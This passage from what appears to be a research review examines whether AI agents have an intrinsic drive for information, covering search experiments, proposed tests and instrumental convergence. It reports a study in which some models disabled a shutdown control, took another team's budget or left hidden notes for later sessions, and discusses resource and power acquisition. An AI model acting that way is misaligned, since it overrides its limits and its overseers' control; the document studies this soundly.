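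The searching also depended heavily on the model's settings. When the tool was broken, Qwen3-32B, the largest of the open models, answered from memory on 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. With reasoning on, it also began to answer too early when the tool was about to recover. A drive should be stable across situations, but the tendency to search nearly disappeared when the researchers changed one setting.

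Agents trained to search can also stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which such agents answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. A drive for information should make an agent search too much, not too little. Agents that do both are probably bad at judging when to stop.

Habit is still only the best guess. Zhang and colleagues think their agents have trouble turning judgments into actions, and Balleine and Dezfouli warn that a similar problem can look like habit. The basic instructions also didn't tell the agents that their actions were limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so as far as they knew, searching again had no downside.

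Claude Sonnet 5, one of the more capable models, was the one partial exception. It was about 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start than when it had worked for the first two results. But it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it stop.

### Whether a price or a better estimate helps

Zhang and colleagues also told agents about the limit on actions and the penalty for not answering. The smaller models then answered more often, but usually with their last action. When the researchers raised the limit from 8 actions to 16, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer and did no better.

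The researchers then added a penalty of 0.05 points per search, with a correct answer worth 1 point. An agent that answers after five useless results loses 0.25 points, while one that waits until its eighth action loses 0.35. The smaller models still waited, giving up an extra 0.1 points for results they would call useless, much as monkeys give up juice for early information. However, the monkeys actually lost juice, whereas the models only read about the penalty in their instructions and had not been trained with it. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

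An agent also needs to know how likely it is to be right without searching. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied agents that could look something up once before answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point without a search and 0.9 points after one. If the agent would be right 80% of the time after searching, then searching earns an average of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 points. The agent should answer without searching if it is more than 72% sure of its answer.

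Language models often misjudge these chances. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.618, on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting the stated figures using the model's past results reduced the gap to 0.029. Agents given such estimates in their instructions made better decisions about when to search, and further training improved those decisions again. Ordinary training on reward had not taught them to adjust their searching in this way.

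Some over-searching therefore seems to happen because a model misjudges what it already knows. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train models to seek information, describes predicting how useful a search will be as an open problem. But better predictions wouldn't fully solve the problem for Zhang's agents, which judged their results correctly and still didn't act on those judgments.

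### Overlooking the answer

An agent with a general drive to find things out should investigate when it comes across something surprising and relevant. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, call this environmental curiosity. They tested for it by putting a task's complete solution where the agent was likely to see it. In two sets of programming and computer tasks, the solution was in a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, it was available through a command described in its documentation as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

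| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution or its description | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied computer tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It saw the documentation in 97.54% of its AppWorld runs and used the command in 0.53%.

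This information was useful because following the solution guaranteed success. Without the added solution, gpt-oss-120b completed 40.5% of the AppWorld tasks, so learning it would have raised the chance of success by about 60 percentage points and taken only one command. Both a curious agent and one that only calculated the value of information should have run that command. But adding the solution raised the model's success rate only to 43.1%.

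Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in the runs where they saw a solution but did not use it. The model found no case where an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. In most of those runs, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. Agents were able to understand it, since they used it and succeeded much more often when the researchers put it in the user's request.

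The researchers suggest that training teaches agents to look for specific things. In their training examples, a command nearly always returns what the expert expected, so agents get little practice at noticing unexpected results. This would explain how an agent can search constantly and still overlook the answer. It also counts against the idea that rewarding useful searches produces a general interest in information.

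More reasoning led gpt-oss-120b to use the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%. Instructions to investigate every file also helped, but giving agents a special file-editing tool made them less likely to look at the solution. Three kinds of extra training failed to make agents more curious.

Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning. These are all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results may be weak evidence about current agents. In a different kind of experiment, a newer model showed signs of following up on surprises.

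### Agents with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied six models that were given no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its notes at the end of one cycle became its starting point for the next. It could store memories and write to a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

In seven of the 18 runs the agent pursued projects, in seven it reflected philosophically on its own nature, and in four it experimented on its own thinking. In one project, OpenAI's o3 began with how ants find food and then designed an algorithm based on it. In one of the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle.

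The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so this behavior shouldn't be taken as spontaneous curiosity. The agents also had almost nothing to investigate except their own writing. Several models behaved alike in all three of their runs, but some of that consistency is unsurprising because the study used settings that allow little randomness.

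In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave each of 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 its own copy of a simulated island to explore alone for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent controlled a body through text commands and kept written notes. Every hour, the researchers put the objects back and restarted each agent with only its earlier notes.

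The agents climbed hills, built towers, spelled their names in cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block went unusually high when thrown mid-jump, and guessed that the block kept the speed of the jump. If so, a block thrown while falling should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, and the agent tried this and found that it did not. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers had not known was possible in their own simulation.

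These discoveries proved useful when the researchers later gave the 13 agents specific goals and compared them with 13 newcomers to the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the newcomers. When the researchers deleted every mention of the jumping throw from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the tallest peak, up from one minute.

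The island agents resembled curious animals far more than Zhang's or Engländer's agents did, but they often needed prompting to keep going. After a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers restarted them every hour. When a model stopped, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

Some agents also stopped investigating early. One tried jumping, decided it was useless for climbing and wrote itself a note not to waste time on it. It never climbed a hill in 30 hours, although all the other agents learned to. Instead it arranged the same cubes into a different picture nearly every hour.

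Other agents without a task have been less active. The six long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) ran on several companies' models and could use the open internet, but at first they did almost nothing except react to messages, so the researchers changed the design.

None of these agents had to give anything up to explore. The island experiment shows what one model does in its free time, but not whether it would neglect a task to learn something useless.

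### Instructions, imitation and a trained character

The instructions for most of the island agents described them as "naturally curious" and easily bored. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist quoted in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), suggests the agents might only be following their prompt or imitating people.

To test the effect of the prompt, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with much shorter instructions and no description of a curious character. These agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the earlier ones, so the description can't be the main cause. But they were still asked, in the template for their notes, to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which could account for some of the experiments.

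The researchers also gave the full description to agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. These agents explored much less, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The agents' software also differed, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference in exploration is probably partly due to the model.

Human writing is one possible source of this behaviour. The agents made hearts, constellations and a memorial to a ring they had lost in the sea, all familiar from human culture. Cloos and colleagues reply that the agents can't simply have been repeating examples from their training, because they learned new facts about a new world. That rules out copying particular actions, but a model that has read many stories about inventive castaways could still play one on an island it has never seen, and playing one convincingly would include running experiments.

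Deliberate training may also explain the exploration. Anthropic said in 2024 that it trains Claude to have traits such as curiosity. Phillip Isola, a co-author of the island study, told reporters that the agent had learned from human culture and from training by Anthropic's engineers. If Anthropic's training explains the exploration, the study is not evidence that rewarding task completion produces curiosity unintentionally. The differences between companies' models fit this explanation, but they could also reflect differences in ability. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on the study's measures of play as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

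A curious character might also affect only how a model talks. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar et al., 2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations. Only 17–28% invited explanation, reflection or exploration, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Most of the others, such as "Would you like me to continue?", helped with the task or kept the conversation going. GPT-4 and Claude models asked proportionally more curious questions than some small open models, but their conversations were with different people and on different topics.

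Users tended to reply to the curious questions at greater length and with more reasoning. This suggests such questions are useful, but not that the model wants to know the answers, since a teacher may ask pupils about their assumptions only to make them think. Borah and colleagues use "curiosity" only for the models' observable behaviour and don't attribute an inner state to them.

### Whether present agents only sample

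So far, the dispute has been over whether capable agents will want information for its own sake or only calculate its value. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue for a third view, that present agents' exploration is only random variation and not curiosity of any kind.

A language model turns the text in front of it into probabilities for what comes next, and the software draws from these. Searching the web adds to the text, and other methods draw more varied responses. But none of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the agent is only sampling in different ways from something fixed. They would call an agent curious only if it does four things:

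- predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions
- improves those predictions from what it observes as it goes along
- chooses actions partly for how much it expects to learn
- keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its input.

An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose for itself what to investigate.

By these criteria, an agent studying a new material is curious if it keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts, and runs the experiment that best distinguishes them. An agent that thinks of many ideas and tests them in any order doesn't meet the criteria.

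Fixed weights are a weak reason to deny that an agent can learn or be curious. The networks that explored slot machines almost ideally also had fixed weights after training. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that a model can improve its predictions, within limits, as its input grows. Their case against current agents depends mainly on how the agents choose actions and whether they retain what they learn.

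Zhang's and Engländer's results support their view about how agents choose actions, because an agent that acted in order to learn would not keep querying a tool it judged useless, or overlook a command that would give it the whole solution.

The island agents are harder to dismiss. They kept their discoveries in notes that survived every restart, and deleting a discovery removed the skill that depended on it. This is close to the retention test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose. The agent that threw a block while falling had also made a prediction, chosen an action that would test it and recorded the result. Amayuelas and colleagues could reply that storing notes is not enough, and that a few good experiments don't show that a wish to learn guided the agent's choices in general. The agents also spent many hours laying out patterns that taught them little, and nobody measured how informative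 their actions were compared with the alternatives.

Amayuelas and colleagues say that when a system's inner workings are hard to inspect, the right conclusion is that curiosity has not been demonstrated. That conclusion fits the island agents better than the paper's headline claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

Their criteria also don't settle whether an agent has an intrinsic drive for information. In their test of whether an agent acts to learn, it chooses between actions that are about equally good for its task. An agent could pass by preferring the more informative action when this lost it nothing, yet never give up reward to learn something useless. Another agent could have a drive and still fail every criterion, for example by neglecting its work to open one document after another without predicting or remembering their contents.

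## How to tell a drive from exploration that serves another goal

An agent that opens a file with no bearing on its task may simply want to know what the file contains. Or it may believe there is a small chance that the file will help, or open every file it sees out of habit. If a useful file would bring 100 points and the agent thinks one such file in a hundred is useful, it can justify losing up to 1 point to look. An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes can explain almost any search by assuming that the agent thought it might help.

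Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They split an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the agent's mistakes and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Take an agent that always opens a project's change log. It may want to open the log and plan well. It may want nothing and have a planner that chooses to open the log regardless. It may also hate opening the log and have a planner that always picks the action it likes least.

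Watching the agent in more situations doesn't rule out any of these pairs of planner and reward, because each can reproduce everything the agent does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since the absurd pairs take hardly any more space to describe than the policy. The observer has to assume something about how the agent plans, for example that it usually prefers more reward to less. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about how a machine could infer what people want, but their proof works for any agent.

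A test for a drive is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about the agent's planning, so it helps to combine tests that rely on different assumptions.

| Change | An agent that calculates | An agent with a drive | An agent with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every use of the information | stops once it notices | keeps looking | keeps looking for a while |
| Raise the price | pays up to the expected gain | pays more than the expected gain | hardly reacts |
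| Leave only one choice to make | has no preference for the less-known option | still prefers it | prefers it as much as before |
| Hand over the contents first | doesn't look | looks elsewhere | looks anyway |
| Offer a familiar source and an unread one, both useless | is indifferent | picks the unread one | picks the familiar one |
| Change the task or the wording | follows the usefulness | keeps its taste for information | may lose the routine |
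| Inspect the network | finds searches driven by expected usefulness | finds a separate value for learning | finds searches triggered by a cue |

### Useless information and the hope that it will help

The most direct test is to remove every use of the information, but the agent has to know that the information is useless. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, were unusually careful about this. In their version of the balloon game described earlier, 150 people could look up after each round how far the balloon would have gone. The researchers set the limit at random every time and explained this in the instructions. After rounds in which people had kept their points, they looked 67% of the time when looking was free and 18% when they had to give up 5 points. They felt worse after looking, mostly because they saw how much more they could have won.

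The researchers also simulated players who adjusted their pumping to the limits they had seen, and players who knew only whether each balloon had burst. Seeing the limits earned a player at most 0.014 extra points per round. The information was useless in practice, but the participants may have thought they were learning something about the balloons.

FitzGibbon and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with 361 new people and only one round that counted. People still wanted to know, even though they had no later round in which to use the information.

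The same change would work for an AI agent if it kept no notes and the session ended after its choice. But this would not rule out habit, because an agent that looked things up thousands of times in training might do so again here. The agent also might not believe that the session was about to end.

### Finding the highest price

A price test needs a definition of the most that an agent will pay, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models sums from €0.10 to €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as a long wait. It took a model's price to be the sum that the model accepted half the time. The same method works for buying information. If an agent buys at price c with probability

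P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − c\*)/s))

then c\* is the price at which it buys half the time, and s measures how gradually its purchases fall off. With c\* = 2 and s = 0.5, the agent buys 88% of the time at a price of 1 and 12% of the time at a price of 3. An agent with a habit would have a nearly flat curve, so its c\* would mean little.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred how much language models would pay for various features of a trip. These prices were generally higher than a human benchmark, and they changed when the prompt described a different kind of customer or the user's past choices. A single price from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a stable preference.

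Raising a document's price can also change how good an agent thinks it is. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), models bought passages of text to answer questions. One model, Llama 2, avoided cheap passages, perhaps because it took a low price as a sign of low quality. An agent like that might buy a useless document more often as its price rose, because it thought the document must be good.

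As a control, the same experiments let models buy two passages that contained identical information at the same price. Neither an agent that calculates whether a passage is worth its price nor one that wants information for its own sake would buy both, because the second passage adds nothing new. An agent that buys both is confused or careless, so its other purchases are poor evidence of what it values.

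### Subtracting the use of the information

When information has some use, an experimenter can subtract that use from the price. What remains is the k points of satisfaction from simply knowing:

k = c\* − VoI

The value of information should be calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so that a mistake about the odds isn't counted as curiosity. Suppose a software agent must choose between two fixes, only one of which works, and earns 10 points for choosing correctly. It says it is 90% sure of fix A, and a test log would show which fix works. Choosing now earns 9 points on average, and reading the log first earns 10, so the log is worth 1 point. If the agent will give up at most 1.6 points to read the log, k is 0.6, and the agent seems to value knowing for its own sake.

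But suppose the agent reports a 90% chance and acts as if it were 84%. Choosing now is then worth only 8.4 points to it, the log is worth 1.6, and k is zero. This gap of six percentage points between the chance it reports and the chance it acts on would look exactly like a drive.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for such gaps. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in a separate conversation asked them to decide what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient, also knowing its decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis. For example, if a model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of disease, but 80% of those it treats are ill and only 60% of those it doesn't treat are, it has information that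 the stated probability leaves out. The decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

On diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, the models' stated beliefs did not reflect all their knowledge, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Stated beliefs are therefore good enough to use with capable models, but a small k could easily result from errors in them. Even when the test finds no conflict, that doesn't prove the stated belief is the real one.

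Mistaken beliefs are less likely to confound the test when the information has no use. Suppose the agent has already submitted fix A and cannot change it, but still pays 0.6 points for the log. If it wrongly thinks it might be allowed to change its answer, the log is worth 1 point to it multiplied by the chance it gives to that. It would have to put the chance at 60% to justify the price, and a few questions should reveal a mistake that big. But if the right fix earned 1,000 points instead of 10, the log would be worth 100 points to an agent that could still switch, and a 0.6% chance would be enough to justify the price.

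The best test therefore combines low stakes with a price that is high relative to them, but low stakes may also weaken the drive. *When knowledge hurts* reports an experiment in which people were more eager to see the result of a lottery when its average prize was larger or its two possible prizes were further apart, although the result was equally useless to them in every case. An agent with the same preference might pay a good deal for news when the stakes are high but nothing when they are low.

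### When only one choice is left

The Horizon Task is a standard psychology task that changes how useful information is without changing the information itself. Wilson and colleagues introduced it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). A participant plays many short games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around an average that stays fixed for the game. The first four plays are forced, with either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The participant then gets either one free choice or six.

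When participants have six choices, it can be worth trying the machine that has appeared only once, because they can use what they learn in later choices. They have no chance to do this when they get only one choice. Researchers compare the first free choice in both kinds of game, when the participant has seen the same amount.

The usual analysis estimates an information bonus, A, in points. Let d be the average payout seen from the less-known machine minus the average seen from the other. In simplified form, the probability of picking the less-known machine is

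P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + A)/σ))

where σ is the amount of noise in the choice. Someone who is equally likely to pick either machine when the less-known one has paid 4 points less has an information bonus of 4.

An agent that calculates how useful information will be for later choices should have no bonus with one choice left and a positive one with six. An agent with a drive should have a positive bonus in both cases and a larger one with six choices. An agent with a habit of trying unfamiliar things should have the same positive bonus in both.

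People do adjust to the horizon. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 participants and found a clearly larger bonus with six choices than with one. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* defines directed exploration, the deliberate choice of the less-known option, as the change in information seeking between the two horizons. A drive equally strong at both horizons would cancel out of that difference, so the comparison measures only instrumental exploration.

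*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* gives a good reason to subtract the bonus with one choice left. People differ in how much they like or dislike unknown odds, and the single-choice games provide a baseline for this. A participant who would give up 3 points to learn about a machine, but dislikes uncertain odds by 5 points, would have a bonus of −2. The task can't separate the desire to learn from the dislike of uncertain odds because the only way to learn about a machine is to gamble on it.

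A small change to the experiment would separate a drive for information from a dislike of uncertain odds. On the last choice, the participant could play either machine and then pay to see what the other would have given. The gamble would already be over, so a dislike of uncertain odds could not affect whether they paid.

Luo and colleagues also found that people explore partly by choosing more randomly. Neural networks predicted 81% of first choices in the single-choice games and 73% in the longer ones, and people became more predictable as they had fewer choices left. Random choice can lead someone to the less-known machine even if they have no interest in learning about it. Counting how often an agent tries unfamiliar things will therefore overstate how much it wants to know about them.

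Researchers have also given the task to language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), an early OpenAI model played a text version and lost about as much potential reward as people did in the single-choice games. But an agent can earn an ordinary score with or without a small preference for information. *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a set of psychological tests for language models. It counts a model's first choice as directed exploration whenever the model picks the machine that has appeared less often. A model may pick that machine only because it has given higher rewards so far, so a high count with one choice left wouldn't demonstrate a drive unless the payouts were matched.

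### Fresh sources, old routines and new settings

The tests so far rule out calculation better than they rule out habit. The devaluation test described earlier can help separate habit from desire. In the version in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a mouse drinks its fill of either the flavour that a lever used to deliver or a different one before it gets the lever back. A mouse with a habit presses about as much in both cases.

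The equivalent for an AI agent is to put the contents of the change log in its instructions and see what it opens next. An agent with a drive should skip the log, since it already knows the contents, and open a file it hasn't read, while an agent with a habit should still open the log. The other file should be about as long and as unfamiliar as the log was before the test, or the agent might pick it for some other reason.

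Another method is to make the action prevent the result it used to bring. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people learned to press a key that earned coins 60% of the time, while waiting earned nothing. The rule then changed so that waiting earned coins 90% of the time and pressing 60%. For an AI agent, the experimenter could supply a document automatically unless the agent searched for it. An agent with a drive for information should then stop searching.

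Molinero and colleagues expected people to adapt less well after more practice, but found no such effect. In the first experiment, people pressed in about 90% of seconds during training. After the change, this fell to 38% for a key with 24 blocks of practice and 36% for a key with six. Many kept pressing to some extent, but their ratings of the new rule varied widely, so some had probably misunderstood it. A similar test of an AI agent should therefore include a question about what the agent thinks searching now does. Finding no habit would be only weak evidence that the agent has none, since this kind of test failed to find one in people after three days of training.

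A drive should also persist when the setting changes. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* points out that people have given up money, exerted effort and endured pain to learn useless lottery results. Their interest therefore doesn't depend on one kind of sacrifice. An experimenter could vary an agent's tools, its subject matter and what it has to give up, and remove any instruction to be thorough. One agent described earlier nearly stopped searching when researchers switched on its reasoning mode, as we would expect if its searching were a routine.

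An agent that fails to search may also lack skill rather than interest. Engländer and colleagues found that agents did best on the ordinary tasks under the same settings that made them most likely to follow up an unexpected solution. A test of a drive should therefore begin with cases where information is plainly useful, to check that the agent can find and use it.

### A key that opens no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published in February 2026, reports something close to a uselessness test. The agent, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal square. It could see the whole grid, and its instructions explained the symbols. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75%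 of its wasted moves were towards the key.

These wasted moves were rare, as about 97% of the agent's moves were the best available. In another version, the agent had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

The experiment shows that a language model can be drawn to an object that usually helps it reach a goal, even when the object has no use. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would make this closer to habit than to desire. They didn't vary how far the agent had to go for the key, so we can't compare the distance it would travel with the key's usefulness. The agent could also see everything from the start, so it learned nothing by picking up the key. To test for a drive to gather information,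 a new version could replace the key with a sealed note, hide part of the grid, and tell the agent in some runs that the note had nothing to do with the route.

The same researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's picture of the grid from the network's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this decoded grid. Much of the agent's apparent lack of purpose therefore probably came from mistaken beliefs about where things were.

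If a probe could read how useful an agent expects a file to be, researchers studying curiosity could check whether the agent opens files it expects to be useless, without relying on what the agent says. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. The stronger test is to change the network's internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. In the grid world, this worked only when the researchers changed all the network's layers at once, so they could not trace the agent's choices to a particular part of the network.

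### Shortcuts with and without a use

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the best published example of a matched comparison. It tested ten language models on seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget, disabling a shutdown control or leaving hidden notes for future sessions. Each task came in eight versions that differed in whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it was useful, and whether the official procedure worked.

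The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Making the official procedure impossible raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical didn't change the rate.

The most relevant comparison is between two versions that allowed the shortcut. The models took it in about 8.1% of runs when it was useful and about 0.5% when it was useless. An agent that wanted budgets or control for their own sake would have had a reason to take them in both versions, so the result fits models calculating what would be useful much better than models acting on a drive or habit.

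However, none of the seven tasks was about finding something out, and a model might treat documents differently from budgets. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If models acted on a drive in 1% of runs, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no cases in 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that they recorded the models' behaviour, not any drives behind it.

Their design would be easy to adapt. The tempting action could be reading a folder that the agent is allowed to open. Reading it would help with the task in one version but couldn't help in the other. The drop in reading between the two versions would measure instrumental searching. Any reading that remained in the second version might come from a drive or a habit, and the other tests could then be used to distinguish them.

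### Means and ends in what models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied stated preferences instead of actions. They repeatedly asked models which of two situations they would prefer and used the answers to give each situation a numerical utility. To find out whether models value some situations as means to an end, they wrote 20 two-step problems. Each had two starting situations and two possible endings, with a given chance of each start leading to each ending.

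Suppose the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0. If one starting situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and another 20%, an agent that cares only about endings should value the first at 7 and the second at 2. More capable models had utilities that matched this pattern more closely. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it didn't arise just because the method could fit any pattern.

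This is evidence that capable models can value a means for what it leads to, whereas an agent with an information drive would also value information for its own sake. Mazeika and colleagues reported only the general pattern, but their method could be used to test information separately. The starting states could be "you read the report before deciding" and "you decide without reading it". Suppose a good decision is worth 10 points more than a bad one. If reading raises the chance of a good decision from 20% to 70%, the model should value the first state 5 points more than the second. A gap of 6 would mean that the model puts 1 extra point on having read the report. If reading doesn't change the chance, the whole of any gap in favour of reading would be extra.

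A model may say it prefers learning simply because it has learned to speak as a curious character. In open-ended questions, even the largest models named the option with their highest utility only a little over 60% of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. This makes it less likely that the answers are just isolated remarks, but it doesn't show that a model would give up anything real to read the report.

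### What would count as good evidence

A convincing experiment would use an agent trained only to earn points on varied tasks, with no bonus for exploring and no instruction to be curious. After submitting its final answer, the agent could spend some of its points to read a file it had never seen. It would keep no notes and have no further tasks. The agent would first have to say correctly that the file's contents could not affect its score, and its other choices would have to fit that belief.

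Good evidence of a drive would be that the agent regularly gives something up to get the file, and does so less often when it has to give up more. It should not give anything up for a blank file, a second copy or a file whose contents it has already seen, and when one source runs out it should move to a new one. The same pattern should appear when the task, the wording and what the agent gives up are changed.

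Researchers should also test the same model before its training on the tasks. If it already bought files just as readily, the preference probably came from human writing or from earlier training that gave it a curious character. The best confirmation of a drive would come from reducing an internal signal for how much the agent expects to learn. If the agent then stopped buying files while its estimate of its score stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that it had been buying them only to improve its score.

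No published study appears to have run this combination of tests on a trained AI agent. Experiments with monkeys come closer, because the animals gave up water or juice for early news they could not use, and researchers recorded their brain activity. Among language models, the agents that kept querying a broken search tool came closest, but the penalty for searching existed only in their instructions.

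## What a drive for information would mean for power and resources

An agent driven to gather information needs resources to do it. Searching and interpreting the results both take computation. Much of the world's information is behind passwords and paywalls, so the agent needs permission, money or a way to break in. If nobody has recorded a fact yet, the agent needs cameras or laboratory equipment to observe it. All this takes time, so the agent also needs people to leave it running.

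Computers, money and access are useful for much more than learning, so an agent that acquires them to learn also gains power. Even a modest amount of hardware might let many copies of an agent learn at once. Steinhardt assumes that a future model thinking at human speed would need at most 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, about 40% of what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. A company with 3,500 of these chips could then run 8,750 copies, each reading something different.

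### Knowledge as a means to other goals

An agent can want these resources without valuing information for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems will have certain drives unless their designers counteract them. These "drives" are tendencies to pursue whatever is useful for other goals, so they are not intrinsic. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading for this reason. Few people would say they have a drive to fill in their tax return, even though doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their goals.

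Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include survival, better technology, resources and better thinking. Since an agent that knows more usually makes better decisions, he expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals.

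Bostrom sees no general reason for capable agents to seek useless knowledge. An agent that can get reliable advice from experts may need to know little itself, and if knowledge takes effort to acquire or store, it may prefer to have less. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain.

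He expects the drive for resources to be much stronger. A superintelligence without rivals could eventually colonise much of the observable universe by launching a single self-copying space probe, with little effort beyond the launch itself. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant matter to build defences, or computers that plan how to run the planet better. Additional resources might be far less useful than the first ones, but they would also take far less effort to acquire.

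Instrumental convergence therefore already predicts agents that gather a great deal of information and resources. An intrinsic drive would mainly change when they stop.

### When the searching stops

Suppose each query takes 1.5 points off an agent's score. The first query is worth 8 points to the agent's task, and each later query is worth half as much as the one before. One agent values queries only for their help with the task. The other also gets 2 points of satisfaction from every query.

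| Query | Worth to the task | Net gain, task only | Net gain, with the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 2nd | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4th | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.02 | −1.48 | 0.52 |

The agent that values only the task stops after three queries, with a net gain of 9.5 points, while the agent with the drive never stops, because even a useless query adds half a point to its total. After 20 queries, it has used 30 points on information worth about 16 to the task. That is a loss of 14 points for its owner, but the agent also counts 40 points for satisfying the drive, which brings its own total to a gain of 26.

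A weaker drive has much less effect. If each query gives the agent 1 point of satisfaction, it makes a fourth query, breaks even on the fifth and then has no reason to continue. It searches forever only if the satisfaction from a query exceeds the points it loses by making one, so anything that reduces that loss can turn a weak drive for information into an endless search.

This also changes how much the agent wants better hardware. Suppose faster computers would reduce the points lost per query to 0.5. The agent that counts only its task would then make four queries and finish 13 points ahead instead of 9.5, so it should give up at most 3.5 points for the computers. The agent with the stronger drive would save 1,000 points if it expects to make 1,000 queries, so almost all of the computers' value to it comes from its drive for information.

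A drive that fades as the agent satisfies it, as thirst does, would be far less of a problem. If the 2 points of satisfaction also halved with each query, the fourth query would bring only 1.25 points in total, so the agent would stop after three, like the agent without a drive.

Large stakes can also prolong a purely instrumental search, depending on how quickly the value of information falls. If we multiply the task values in the table by 1,000, the agent without a drive makes 13 queries instead of three. If the value falls more slowly, so that the second query is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on, the agent makes five queries at the original stakes and 5,333 at the higher ones.

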